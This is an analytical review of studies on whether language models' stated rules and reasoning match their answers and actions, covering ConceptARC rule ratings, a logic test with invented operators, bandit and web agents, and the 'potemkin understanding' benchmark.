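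These cases do not count as mismatches. If o3 states a rule about repeating stretches and produces the grid that this rule gives, its reasoning and output agree. Even an incorrect rule can agree with a correct grid. In *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, a poster on the same experiments, Beger, Fu and colleagues describe a puzzle where o3 proposed deleting every region that touches the edge of the grid. The intended rule was to delete the top and bottom shapes. o3's rule failed on two of the example pairs, but its test grid was right.

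Wrong grids are better evidence than correct ones of whether the rule and the output draw on the same knowledge. With text input and Python, o3 produced 117 wrong grids, and 103 of them came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Its rules described its grids in 98.1% of all cases, which leaves about nine exceptions. Even if all nine were among the wrong grids, roughly nine in ten wrong grids would still have followed the stated rule. Integrated understanding predicts this pattern, which also appears when a person believes haikus have 5-8-5 syllables and writes them that way. However, o3 wrote the rule and the grid in one response, after reasoning that may already have determined both. The result shows that the same idea shaped the rule and the grid in that response, but not that o3 would use the rule if asked about it separately.

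### Right rules with wrong grids

When o3 received the puzzles as images, its accuracy fell to 5.6% without Python and 29.2% with it. In the Python condition, 94 of its 340 wrong grids (27.6%) came with the intended rule. Across all items in that condition, o3 stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time, well above its 29.2% accuracy on grids. The gap between stated rules and correct grids was similar for Gemini (23.5% against 5.8%) and Claude (14.4% against 6.9%).

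The most likely cause is that the models misread the pictures. A blurred picture is enough to show that the top and bottom shapes have disappeared, but drawing the resulting grid requires knowing the exact number of rows and columns and the position of every shape. The models often got the size of the grid wrong. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in 49.1% of o3's responses to images, 59.7% of Claude's and 77.3% of Gemini's.

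The effect of Python supports this explanation. When o3 could use Python image-processing software to read the picture, its share of correct grids rose by 23.6 percentage points. The share of its rules that matched the intended ones rose by only about 10 points, from 30.4% to 40.0%. If o3 had been unable to apply its rules, reading the picture better should not have improved its grids so much more than its rules.

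In the table, o3's rules for images describe its grids 97.4% of the time, even though o3 states the intended rule and produces a wrong grid on a fifth of the items. These figures seem to conflict, because applying the intended rule correctly gives the right grid. The raters must have accepted most grids as matching the rule when o3 had applied it to a misread picture. Whether such a grid is a mismatch depends on which picture is used. The rule gives a different grid when applied to the real test picture, but it may give exactly the grid o3 drew when applied to the picture as o3 read it.

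The accuracy score overstates how often o3 found the intended concept with text and understates it with images. Counting mismatches would not correct the overstatement. With text, o3 gave the intended rule but a wrong grid on only 2.3% of items, while it gave a right grid but a different rule on 20.6%.

Claude also had many mismatches when the puzzles were given as text (13.3%), which misread pictures can't explain. Some were formatting errors. Beger and colleagues rescored grids that models had written in the wrong notation, such as with brackets around each row or slashes between rows. Claude's score rose from 55.0% to 59.2% with Python and from 60.2% to 72.5% without it, so nearly a third of its failures without Python were correct grids in the wrong notation. The scores of o3 and Gemini at medium effort did not change. Accepting other formats therefore matters a good deal for Claude.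 Beger and colleagues conclude that it makes little difference to their overall results, which is true of the comparison between o3 and people.

Large outputs may be another cause. In counting tasks, the answer is often a single short row, and o3 scored 80% while people scored 61%. In tasks about cleaning up stray cells, the solver has to reproduce most of the grid, and o3 scored 46.7% while people scored 89%. Beger and colleagues take this as a strong sign that models struggle to produce complex grids. But some of the difficulty lay in finding the intended rule. In the clean-up tasks, 52% of the models' text rules that fitted the examples were unintended, compared with an average of about 30% across all concepts.

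### How far the comparison with people holds

The figures for people come from unpublished data collected for the original ConceptARC study. The experimenters recorded no rules for wrong grids, and the team could not classify about 19% of the rules given with correct grids. The 7% figure assumes that none of these unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect. Excluding them raises the share to 8.9%, still far below o3's 27%.

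The gaps in the human data matter more for the broader claim that people find the intended concept more often. With text and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of all items, whether or not its grid was right. The recorded figure for people is 54% of attempts, but the true figure could be much higher because the record leaves out anything they might have said about their wrong grids. The data support a narrower conclusion: when the grid was right, people had usually found the intended concept, and o3 had found it less often.

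People also worked from pictures, while o3 worked from digits. Someone solving the puzzles from rows of numbers might also look for patterns in the numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that others have cited high scores on this text version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, so the rules behind those scores matter however people would do on it. This is a fair answer to claims about the scores, but it leaves open whether people and models differ because of how they think or because of what they were shown.

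A model's rule for an item can also change from one run to the next. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the items, with text and no Python. o3's three grids were all right or all wrong on 81.3% of these items, but its three rules all got the same rating on only 54.3%. Across all its text conditions, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 412 of the 480 items. In many cases, then, o3 could find the intended rule but did not do so reliably, so an unintended rule in a single run is weak evidence that the model could not find the intended concept.

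The rule o3 states in its answer may also differ from its hidden reasoning. Beger and colleagues treat the close match between rules and grids as evidence that the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles. This evidence is weak when an ordinary rule comes with a correct grid, because the model could have found the grid some other way and then described it. The evidence is stronger when a strange rule comes with the specific wrong grid it produces, because the model would have had little reason to invent such a rule afterwards.

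### Using a model to judge the reasoning

Because rating thousands of rules by hand is slow, *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, used a language model to do it. One model attempted 160 ConceptARC tasks three times each, which gave 480 evaluations. A second model read only the reasoning and scored how well it captured the concept, whether or not the final answer was correct. In 38% of the evaluations, a correct answer came from flawed reasoning or a wrong answer followed sound reasoning. Repeated attempts at the same task were inconsistent 34% of the time.

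The 38% is the share of cases in which either the reasoning was sound or the answer was correct, but not both. It doesn't measure how often an answer contradicted its reasoning. It also combines two problems with different remedies, since fixing flawed reasoning behind a correct answer requires a better concept, while fixing a wrong answer that follows sound reasoning requires applying the concept more carefully.

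The nearest equivalent in the human ratings is the sum of the table's two middle columns, which for o3 is about 23% with text and 28% with images, both below 38%. The 38% may be higher because the solver was weaker or because full reasoning contains more flaws than a one-sentence rule, but errors by the judge could also account for part of the difference. If a model's reasoning were sound exactly when its answers were right, and the judge misrated 15% of the reasoning, the measured divergence would still be 15%.

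Beger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could usefully sort rules into their three categories, and they left reliable AI judges as a goal for future work. Their own raters, working independently, disagreed in about 15% of cases, even with the designers' rules to compare against. A model judge would need to match human ratings on a sample of ConceptARC reasoning before anyone could treat the 38% as a measure of the solver alone.

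### Newer models and higher scores

ARC remained hard for AI systems for several years, until reasoning models brought rapid progress. The best entry in the 2024 ARC competition solved about 54% of a private set of tasks. A preview version of o3 then reached 76% on a different set at low effort and 88% at high effort. By September 2026, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) described the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, as nearly saturated.

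Its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, followed a similar course. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported 72.9% in February, when the best single models scored about 54%. Its system generates many candidate answers and has a judge model compare the reasoning behind them. Judging reasoning can thus help identify correct answers, but this is easier than deciding whether a rule captures a concept. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the fixed grids with interactive tasks.

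Beger and colleagues did not rate the rules of models newer than o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody seems to have repeated their hand rating since. They did run a small experiment on GPT-5.2 that bears on the use of number patterns. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which does not change the underlying puzzles. The model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 in two runs was 77.2% and 80.8% with digits, and 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. The drop shows that part of its score depended on the notation, but it does not prove that GPT-5.2 used rules about numbers, because grids written in symbols may be less familiar to the model.

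In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the tasks but all ten in only 23.2%. A model could produce this pattern by using an unintended rule that works on only some grids, or by making mistakes when applying the right rule. Mondorf and colleagues scored only the grids, so their results don't show which happened.

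*PotARCin* avoids human rating by having models write their rule as a Python program, which a computer can run on many new grids. In separate conversations, the same model must also judge whether pairs of grids follow the rule, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. The five models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, these three produced the right grid 84% to 89% of the time. But the five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of tasks, depending on the model.

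The study then compared the programs that passed a task's own examples with the model's other answers. The programs agreed with 99.1% of the correct answers and 21.1% of the wrong ones. *PotARCin* presents the low figure as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But the figure is low mostly because the comparison selects wrong answers, and a correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer. The two can agree only when the program passes the task's examples but departs from the intended rule elsewhere. The low figure does show that most of the errors didn't come from consistently following a different rule, but it doesn't show how often a model with a correct program goes wrong.

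In another of the study's experiments, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed all five tests. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given a single test five times. Without the test that asks for a new pair, the rates were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most failures on these tasks would therefore have appeared even if GPT-5.4 had only answered the same kind of question repeatedly. This fits occasional slips in applying a shared rule better than it fits separate knowledge for each use, though the sample was small, and favourable because the model had already passed every task in it.

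## Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer or action

A slip is easier to recognise when a model writes out all its steps and a program can check each one. If every step is right but the declared answer is wrong, the error lies outside the written reasoning. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, found errors like this in simple logic problems. Other researchers have looked for them in *agents*, models that take actions such as pressing buttons in a game, calling tools or clicking on web pages. An agent makes this kind of error when it gives a sound rationale and then takes an action that doesn't match it.

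### A logic test with invented operators

The Novel Operator Test uses operators that combine two true/false values into one, as AND and OR do. Some have their usual names and others have invented names such as BLIF and TARN. The prompt defines each operator with a truth table, which lists the result for all four combinations of inputs. A model may have memorised how AND behaves, but for BLIF it has to use the table.

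One invented operator, ZENT, serves as a control. It has the same table as XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true:

| First input | Second input | Result of ZENT |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | False |
| True | False | True |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | False |

Each problem applies operators several times in a row, and the number of applications, up to ten, is its depth. Suppose A, C and D are true, B is false, and the question asks for the value of ((A ZENT B) ZENT C) ZENT D. This problem has depth 3, and the working goes as follows:

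1. True ZENT False gives True.
2. True ZENT True gives False.
3. False ZENT True gives True.

The correct answer is True. If a model writes these three steps and then answers False, its reasoning is correct but its answer contradicts the last step.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, gave wrong final answers to 31 of 450 seven-step problems (50 problems for each of nine operators). A program confirmed that all seven steps of its reasoning were correct in all 31. In chains that mixed different operators, 17 of 19 errors also came after correct reasoning.

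In a separate run of 300 new problems, Claude made 34 errors. Each time, its chain of reasoning reached True, but it answered False. Rao and colleagues then gave it a prompt that required it to look up every step in the truth table, and it made no errors in 300 problems.

They also tested whether the 31 faulty chains from the first run were hard to read. In new conversations, Claude read the right value from all 31, and GPT-4o did so from 30. The chains therefore clearly contained the right answer, and Claude could find it. This check resembles two-pass generation, in which a model first reasons freely and then puts the result into the required form.

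### Errors without any reasoning

Many other errors in the test came from models that had hardly reasoned. The standard prompt told them to answer with only "True" or "False". At depth 2, GPT-4o often did so, and it got 62% of XOR problems and 36% of TARN problems right. At depth 3, its scores rose to 92% and 98%, although the problems were longer. On a smaller set of TARN problems at depth 2, asking it to show its work raised its accuracy from 33% to 100%.

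Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, had similar trouble with longer chains. At depth 9, it got only 40% right with the operator QUEX. Its wrong answers averaged two tokens, while its correct answers averaged 340.

These errors are not mismatches, because there is no reasoning for the answer to contradict. The format's restrictions are a better explanation, since the same model could solve the problem when it had space to write out its reasoning.

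A limit on response length can also create false failures here, as it did in Verma's maths tests. With at most 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR at depth 5 and 44% on ZENT. It wrote longer responses for the invented names, and many hit the limit before they were finished. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100% on ZENT, so the lower score wasn't caused by the unfamiliar name itself.

### Whether the error is structural

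Rao and colleagues attribute Claude's errors at depth 7 to a structural property of autoregressive (token-by-token) generation. They cite the chains that Claude later read correctly, and they report that the errors were stable across temperatures, the settings that control how randomly a model picks its tokens.

Their other results make this explanation doubtful. All five models in the test generate text one token at a time, yet GPT-4o and o3-mini stayed at or above 99% accuracy through depth 10. Claude's own errors nearly vanished at depth 8, whereas a structural weakness should persist or worsen as chains get longer. Rao and colleagues suggest that at depth 7 the chain first becomes too long for Claude to extract the answer reliably, and that Claude may adopt a more cautious strategy from depth 8, but they tested neither suggestion. The faulty responses were only about 350 tokens long,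 a small fraction of the text the model can process.

The temperature results are weaker support than they first appear, because only 46% of the original errors recurred at temperature 0. In the other cases, Claude's most probable path through the problem led to the right answer, so the error depended partly on chance. The general pattern may well still be stable across temperatures.

The direction of the errors is more informative. In the first run, too, all 31 wrong answers were "False" where the chain had reached True. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be about one in two billion. A bias towards the word "False" explains this more easily than a gap in understanding, because a model that misunderstood an operator should make mistakes in the steps, and those mistakes should sometimes turn a false result into a true one.

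However, a general bias towards "False" can't be the whole explanation. The 31 errors came from only four operators, with ten from ZENT, eight each from DREM and the familiar IF-THEN, and five from TARN. Claude made no errors with OR, although three of the four rows in its table are true, so a bias towards "False" could have caused many errors there. It also made none with XOR, which has the same table as ZENT. Rao and colleagues conclude that the name alone does not determine whether a model reasons well. The correct steps fit that conclusion, but the difference between ten errors in 50 with ZENT and none in 50 with XOR is too large to put down to chance, so the name does seem to have affected the declared answer.

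### Where the answer appears

The order of the answer and the steps could explain much of this. The standard prompt asked for one word, but Claude wrote a full chain of reasoning anyway. It may have partly complied by opening with an answer such as "False" and then showing its working. The answer would then be a guess made before the reasoning, and the correct steps would show that it was wrong. Rao and colleagues assume the steps came first when they describe the errors as a failure to extract the answer from a long chain.

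An early guess would also partly explain the direction of the errors. If Claude sometimes opened with "False" by default, the guess would count as an error only when the chain later reached True, and would otherwise go unnoticed.

The prompt that removed all the errors both required a look-up at each step and put a line for the final answer after the last step, so its success does not distinguish between the two explanations. A better control would put no constraints on the reasoning and ask only that the answer come last. Rao and colleagues ran this control on GPT-4o at depths 2 and 5, but not on Claude at depth 7, where the unexplained errors occurred.

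If the answer did come last, Claude's errors are unusually clear slips in execution, because it had already written the right value. If the answer came first, the errors belong with the answer-first cases in the picture-and-sentence test, where the explanation could not have helped. (A model may also settle on an answer internally before writing it, which only studies of its internals can detect.) In either case, Claude could have understood the operators.

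### Calculating the best button and pressing another

Agents are a harder test because they must act on their reasoning many times in a row. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a multi-armed bandit game. The model faces several coloured buttons, each with its own unknown average reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible in 50 presses. It has to balance pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far against trying others that may give more.

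A standard method for this is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons with fewer presses. In its textbook form, the score of button $a$ after $t$ presses in total is

$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the button's average reward and $n_a$ is the number of times the player has pressed it. Suppose there are two buttons, and the player has pressed red 15 times for an average of 0.5 and blue 5 times for an average of 0.3. Red scores 1.13 and blue 1.39, so the method chooses blue. A button with no presses has an unlimited bonus, so the method tries every button at least once.

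Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open-weight Google model from 2024, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted a rationale as correct if the model's calculations gave the correct button the highest score, and 87% of the rationales were correct. But the model pressed the best button only 21% of the time and made what they call the greedy choice 58% of the time.

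The percentages are not entirely clear. The 87% is the total of a row that includes the 58% and the 21%, which suggests that all three are shares of all decisions in the game. When its calculations were correct, the model would then have followed them 24% of the time ($21/87$) and made the greedy choice 67% of the time. The study's introduction gives 64% for the greedy choice. On any of these readings, the model acted on a correct calculation less than a quarter of the time.

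This gap is much larger than Claude's in the logic test, but it covers a narrower kind of failure than "knowing without doing" suggests. Schmied and colleagues define the greedy choice as the button with the highest UCB score among those the model has already tried. Once the model has tried every button, the greedy choice is also the best one. So every greedy error is a failure to try one of the remaining untried buttons.

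The same reluctance can also produce many errors in one game, because a model that avoids an untried button on one turn faces almost the same decision on the next and may avoid the button again. The 3,200 decisions in the 64 games therefore amount to far fewer than 3,200 independent tests of whether the model acts on its reasoning.

Two other results suggest that a habit of sticking with known buttons competed with the calculation. In ten-button games where nobody asked for UCB scores, Gemma2 27B tried only about 65% of the buttons when it reasoned first and 25% when it did not. When Schmied and colleagues made the agent try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB method, so it could choose sensibly among buttons it had tried.

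Parsing failures can't explain the result either. When the software found no valid action in a response, it executed a random one, but random presses would not have favoured the greedy button so heavily.

It is less certain that the model's action contradicted a decision it had stated, because the scoring checked the numbers in the rationale but did not require the model to say which button was best. A model could list the right scores, fail to compare them and then press a familiar button. Its action would still not follow from its reasoning, but it would have failed before reaching a decision rather than in acting on one.

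### A plan and a reply in the same record

Some agents put their reasoning and their action in separate fields of one JSON record, which makes a mismatch easy to see. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of agent on fault trees. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as a light that won't turn on, and branches into possible causes until it reaches specific repairs. The model questions a simulated user about one cause at a time. Each reply has a "think" field for reasoning, an "ID" field for the number of the cause it is checking and a "response" field for the message to the user.

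In one example, the user has confirmed that a neural network has an unsuitable number of layers. The think field contains a plan to check one of two possible causes, a training problem called vanishing gradients that can affect very deep networks. But the message in the response field reads like a conclusion rather than a check, because it says that poor data transmission "may be caused by gradient vanishing due to an excessively deep network".

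Wang and colleagues present this as a mismatch between reasoning and action. It is one by the definition used here, but it is mild. The ID field contains the number of the cause the model planned to check, so one of its two outputs follows the plan. In another of their examples, a model makes a similar statement about a possible cause and then asks the user to confirm it. The faulty reply lacks only such a request. The original conversation was in Chinese, and translation may make a tentative question sound more like a statement.

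Their other examples of failure mostly show the opposite problem, in which the plan is wrong and the reply follows it. In one, the plan in the think field skips to a component further down the tree, and the message asks about that component. In another, the user withdraws an earlier observation, but the plan is still to recheck the cause already under consideration, and the model does so.

Planning errors, such as asking again about something the user has already described, were the most common errors for four of the five models tested. They made up between 36.5% of the errors (Qwen3-32B) and 60.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Wang and colleagues note that the model often shows in its think field that it can already tell whether the fault exists, yet fails to move on. This could be a real gap between reasoning and action. But in their printed example, the model also writes in its think field that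 it needs explicit confirmation, and then asks for it in the response. Wang and colleagues did not count how many planning errors contradict the model's stated plan.

### Measurements in agents from 2026

Several studies from 2026 measured such gaps on a larger scale, but they compared different things. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) made the closest comparison, between the decision an agent states and the action it executes, and found that the two almost always matched. Measured inconsistency was about ten times as high when a program searched the free text for the decision as when it read the decision from an explicit tag.

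The first program, like one of Verma's programs for extracting answers, often picked out the wrong part of the reasoning. It took the last action mentioned as the decision, but models also mention options they reject. The paper's title suggests that any real gap would have to come earlier, between the reasoning and the stated decision. Gemma2's behaviour would fit this if it calculated the right scores but never concluded from them which button to press.

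Agents that browse the web show more mismatches between plan and action, partly for reasons outside the model. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), an agent that planned everything in advance performed the step it had planned 89.89% of the time, compared with 82.45% for a standard agent. Some correctly chosen actions failed at first but succeeded on a second or third try with no change of plan. Others failed because the model wrote them in the wrong format, as when it tried to scroll down with a command that the software did not accept.

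Agents can also fail when they are given a correct plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents completed only 38.5% of the plans that people wrote for them. They often repeated actions or took ones that had no effect, which is evidence that carrying out web tasks is hard. The result doesn't show that agents act against their own reasoning, because the reasoning in the plans was not theirs.

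Definitions can also inflate the count of mismatches. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines an "action mismatch" as an action that does not fit the intent in the preceding reasoning step. But its test also requires that the tool suit the task and that the action advance it. An agent that plans a useless search and then runs it could fail this test, even though its reasoning and action agree.

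*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) determined which questions each model needed a tool to answer, then recorded whether it called one. Depending on the model, it called an unneeded tool or failed to call a needed one on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and on 30.8% to 41.8% of questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. These rates compare a model's actions with its actual ability, not with anything it says. A model that doesn't call a calculator because it wrongly believes it can multiply two large numbers counts as a mismatch, even though it acts on its belief.

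*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) comes closer by comparing a model's judgement of whether it needs a tool with what it then does. It takes the percentage of cases with a right judgement and a wrong action, and subtracts the percentage with a wrong judgement and a right action. On tasks that always required a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B, which often judged that it needed a tool but didn't call one. The difference was 1.96 points for the version that reasons before it responds. The study concludes that reasoning mainly helps the model turn a correct judgement into the matching tool call.

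The size of the drop makes this plausible, but the measure can hide mismatches because it subtracts one kind from the other. A difference of about 2 points could mean that 3% of cases had a right judgement with a wrong action and 1% had the reverse, so the judgement and the action differed in correctness 4% of the time. It could also mean that the figures were 22% and 20%, so they differed 42% of the time.

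## Explaining a concept in one question and using it in another

When a model gives an output and explains it in the same response, either can influence the other. Asking for them in separate questions removes that influence. If a model defines a haiku in one question and judges a poem in another, any agreement must come from what it learned in training, or from luck. Mancoridis and colleagues based their study on this design and added a formal argument about when a correct definition is evidence of understanding.

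### When a few answers are enough

The formal argument sets out when a few well-chosen questions are enough to show that someone understands a concept. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation a person might hold, including mistaken ones.

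A *keystone* is a smallest set of strings $S$ that exposes every human misunderstanding:

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \ \Rightarrow \ f = f^*$$

Suppose there are only three strings, and that everyone either understands haikus or believes in the 5-8-5 pattern:

| Interpretation | "A haiku has 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
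| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The definition alone is a keystone here, because the only person who misunderstands the concept gets the definition wrong. The model gets the definition right but misjudges both poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages said to have hidden the lack of real ones. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches $f^*$ on a keystone but differs from $f^*$ on at least one other string. Each string it gets wrong is a *potemkin*.

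The argument depends on the premise that people misunderstand concepts in only a few structured ways. With three strings there are $2^3 = 8$ possible interpretations, and with 20 there are more than a million. If people could hold any of them, every string would have to be in the keystone, and no short exam could show understanding. Exams work for people because people don't hold most of these interpretations, so the same exam works for models only if they don't pass it with misinterpretations that people never have.

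Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models if models can interpret a concept in the same ways people can. (It would be enough for no model to pass a keystone while misunderstanding the rest of the concept.) They accept that a high exam score predicts performance on similar questions, but doubt that it shows a general grasp of the concept.

The framework does not allow for occasional mistakes. An interpretation gives each string one fixed label, so a single misjudged poem means that $f \neq f^*$. A poet who once miscounts a line would fail by this standard too. When Mancoridis and colleagues treat a model's wrong answer as a potemkin, they therefore assume that the answer reflects how the model interprets the concept and not a mistake in applying it.

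### The benchmark and its results

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and 11 psychological biases. The seven models, from 2024 and early 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, it then had to use the concept in three kinds of task:

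- *Classifying*: say whether an example is a true instance of the concept.
- *Generating*: produce an instance that meets extra conditions.
- *Editing*: complete or change an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that the model got wrong. The published averages are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Only the classification figure is doubled to allow for guessing, so the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. On the published scale, classifying looks like their weakest skill, but they made fewer raw errors at it than at the other two tasks. (The proceedings version prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the figures for the individual models average 0.55.)

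An online critic of the study suspects that the doubling was meant to make the numbers look bigger, and halves all three columns, getting 20% for generating and editing. This is a mistake because, according to the captions, only the classification values are scaled. The detailed results confirm this. GPT-4o's published failure rate for generating literary techniques is 0.25 across 12 responses, which is three failures. If that rate had already been doubled, the actual count would be one and a half failures, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to editing, where GPT-4o's rate is also 0.25 across 12 responses.

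The results vary widely by domain. The table gives the average share of wrong answers across the seven models, with the doubling removed from the classification figures.

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory was the easiest domain for classifying and the hardest for generating, while the reverse was true of psychological biases. A general gap between explaining a concept and using it would not produce this pattern, so much of the pattern must come from the particular tasks.

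Some of the game theory tasks demanded a good deal of calculation. One prompt asked for a game whose equilibrium has a player choosing the first of two actions with a given probability, say 0.3. In such an equilibrium, Player 1's probabilities have to leave Player 2 indifferent between her own two actions. One solution is to have Player 2's left action pay 8 if Player 1 takes his first action and 2 if he takes his second, and her right action pay 1 and 5:

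$$0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 2 = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 5 = 3.8$$

The model also has to find payoffs that make Player 1 willing to mix his actions. A student who understands equilibrium could still get this wrong without scratch paper. But a lack of room for intermediate work can't fully explain the failures, because DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it responds and still failed 63% of the game theory generation tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason first, failed 22%.

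The literary prompts added constraints unrelated to the concept. A model might have to illustrate a paradox on the theme of friendship, using dialogue and the word "gravity". According to the proceedings version, graders checked whether responses met the constraints. If they did so strictly, a good paradox without the word "gravity" would count as a failure to use the concept of a paradox.

The averages also give the domains unequal weight. Of the 791 graded edits, 630 came from game theory, because the team could check those automatically and ran each one ten times. If the three domains counted equally, the editing rate would be about 0.35 instead of 0.40.

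None of this explains the plainer failures. In one of the paper's examples of potemkins, a model offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme, meaning a pair of words with similar but not identical sounds. In another, GPT-4o failed to give a valid third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, just after correctly stating that any two sides must together exceed the third. Any number between 5 and 9 would have worked. But the triangle prompt required an answer of only a single number, which may have contributed to the error.

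### Models that reject their own examples

A model might get these questions wrong because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, or because its ideas conflict. The incoherence test is meant to tell these apart by having the model judge its own examples in a new conversation. Each model produced five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts, giving 320 judgements per model.

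The table shows the incoherence scores beside the results of the longer test, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had written. The values in both columns are doubled, so guessing would score 1.

| Model | Reasons before responding | Incoherence | Self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | No | 0.19 | 0.82 |
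| o1-mini | Yes | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | No | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| **Average** | | **0.22** | **0.62** |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves in nearly a third of cases. For the other models, the evidence is much weaker. Gemini misclassified about 27% of the benchmark's examples but contradicted itself in only 4.5% of its judgements. Its errors could come from consistent misconceptions, which this test can't detect. Its own examples may also have been more clear-cut, and so easier to judge, than the ones people had written.

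Very high scores are ambiguous as well. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, which is slightly worse than guessing. Since half of the items were meant to be non-examples, a model that always gave the same verdict would score exactly 1. Claude's score might come from a strong bias towards "yes" or "no", from failing to construct the games it was asked for, or from confusion about the concepts.

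### Whether 0.62 is a lower bound

Mancoridis and colleagues present the self-grading result as a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because every rejected answer means there is an error somewhere, but unnoticed errors are not counted. The average score of 0.62 corresponds to an unexpected verdict in about 31% of cases.

One of their examples shows how such a case can arise. A Claude model wrote a question about two people, where one person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It answered that the two people were third cousins. When asked afresh, it rejected this answer. The answer was right, because the children of two brothers are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins. The model made its mistake in the grading, where it may have either misunderstood cousinship or miscounted the generations.

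Slips alone can produce a high score. Imagine a model that understands every concept but slips in 10% of its answers and, independently, in 10% of its verdicts. It will disagree with itself whenever exactly one of the two goes wrong:

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

Doubling this gives 0.36, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. So 31% can be a lower bound on how often something went wrong, but not on misunderstanding. The doubled figure of 0.62 isn't a bound on either, because doubling assumes that a model always knows the answer or guesses.

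The argument also covers only part of the test. The unexpected verdict is "correct" for answers that a model had deliberately made slightly wrong. A model might give that verdict because it missed the error, possibly through a lapse of attention, or because the alteration had left the answer correct. In the second case, the verdict is right, and the model's only mistake was failing to make the answer wrong.

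The published scores combine the original and altered answers, which makes the highest scores hard to interpret. A judge that approved everything would be wrong about all the altered answers and none of the originals, for a score of about 1, and a judge that rejected everything would score the same. Gemini's 0.86 could therefore reflect a strong tendency to give one verdict more than any confusion about the concepts. The grading instructions may have encouraged rejection, because they required an answer's reasoning to be completely correct too, so a correct answer with one loosely worded sentence could fail.

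Repeating each judgement several times would help distinguish slips from misconceptions. If the model only occasionally rejects its answer about the cousins, the rejection was probably a slip. A misconception should produce the same verdict nearly every time.

### Why the two scores diverge

The three reasoning models had some of the lowest incoherence scores, but they scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on self-grading, where higher is worse. DeepSeek-R1 was more coherent than DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without separate reasoning, but was worse at grading itself (0.50 against 0.38).

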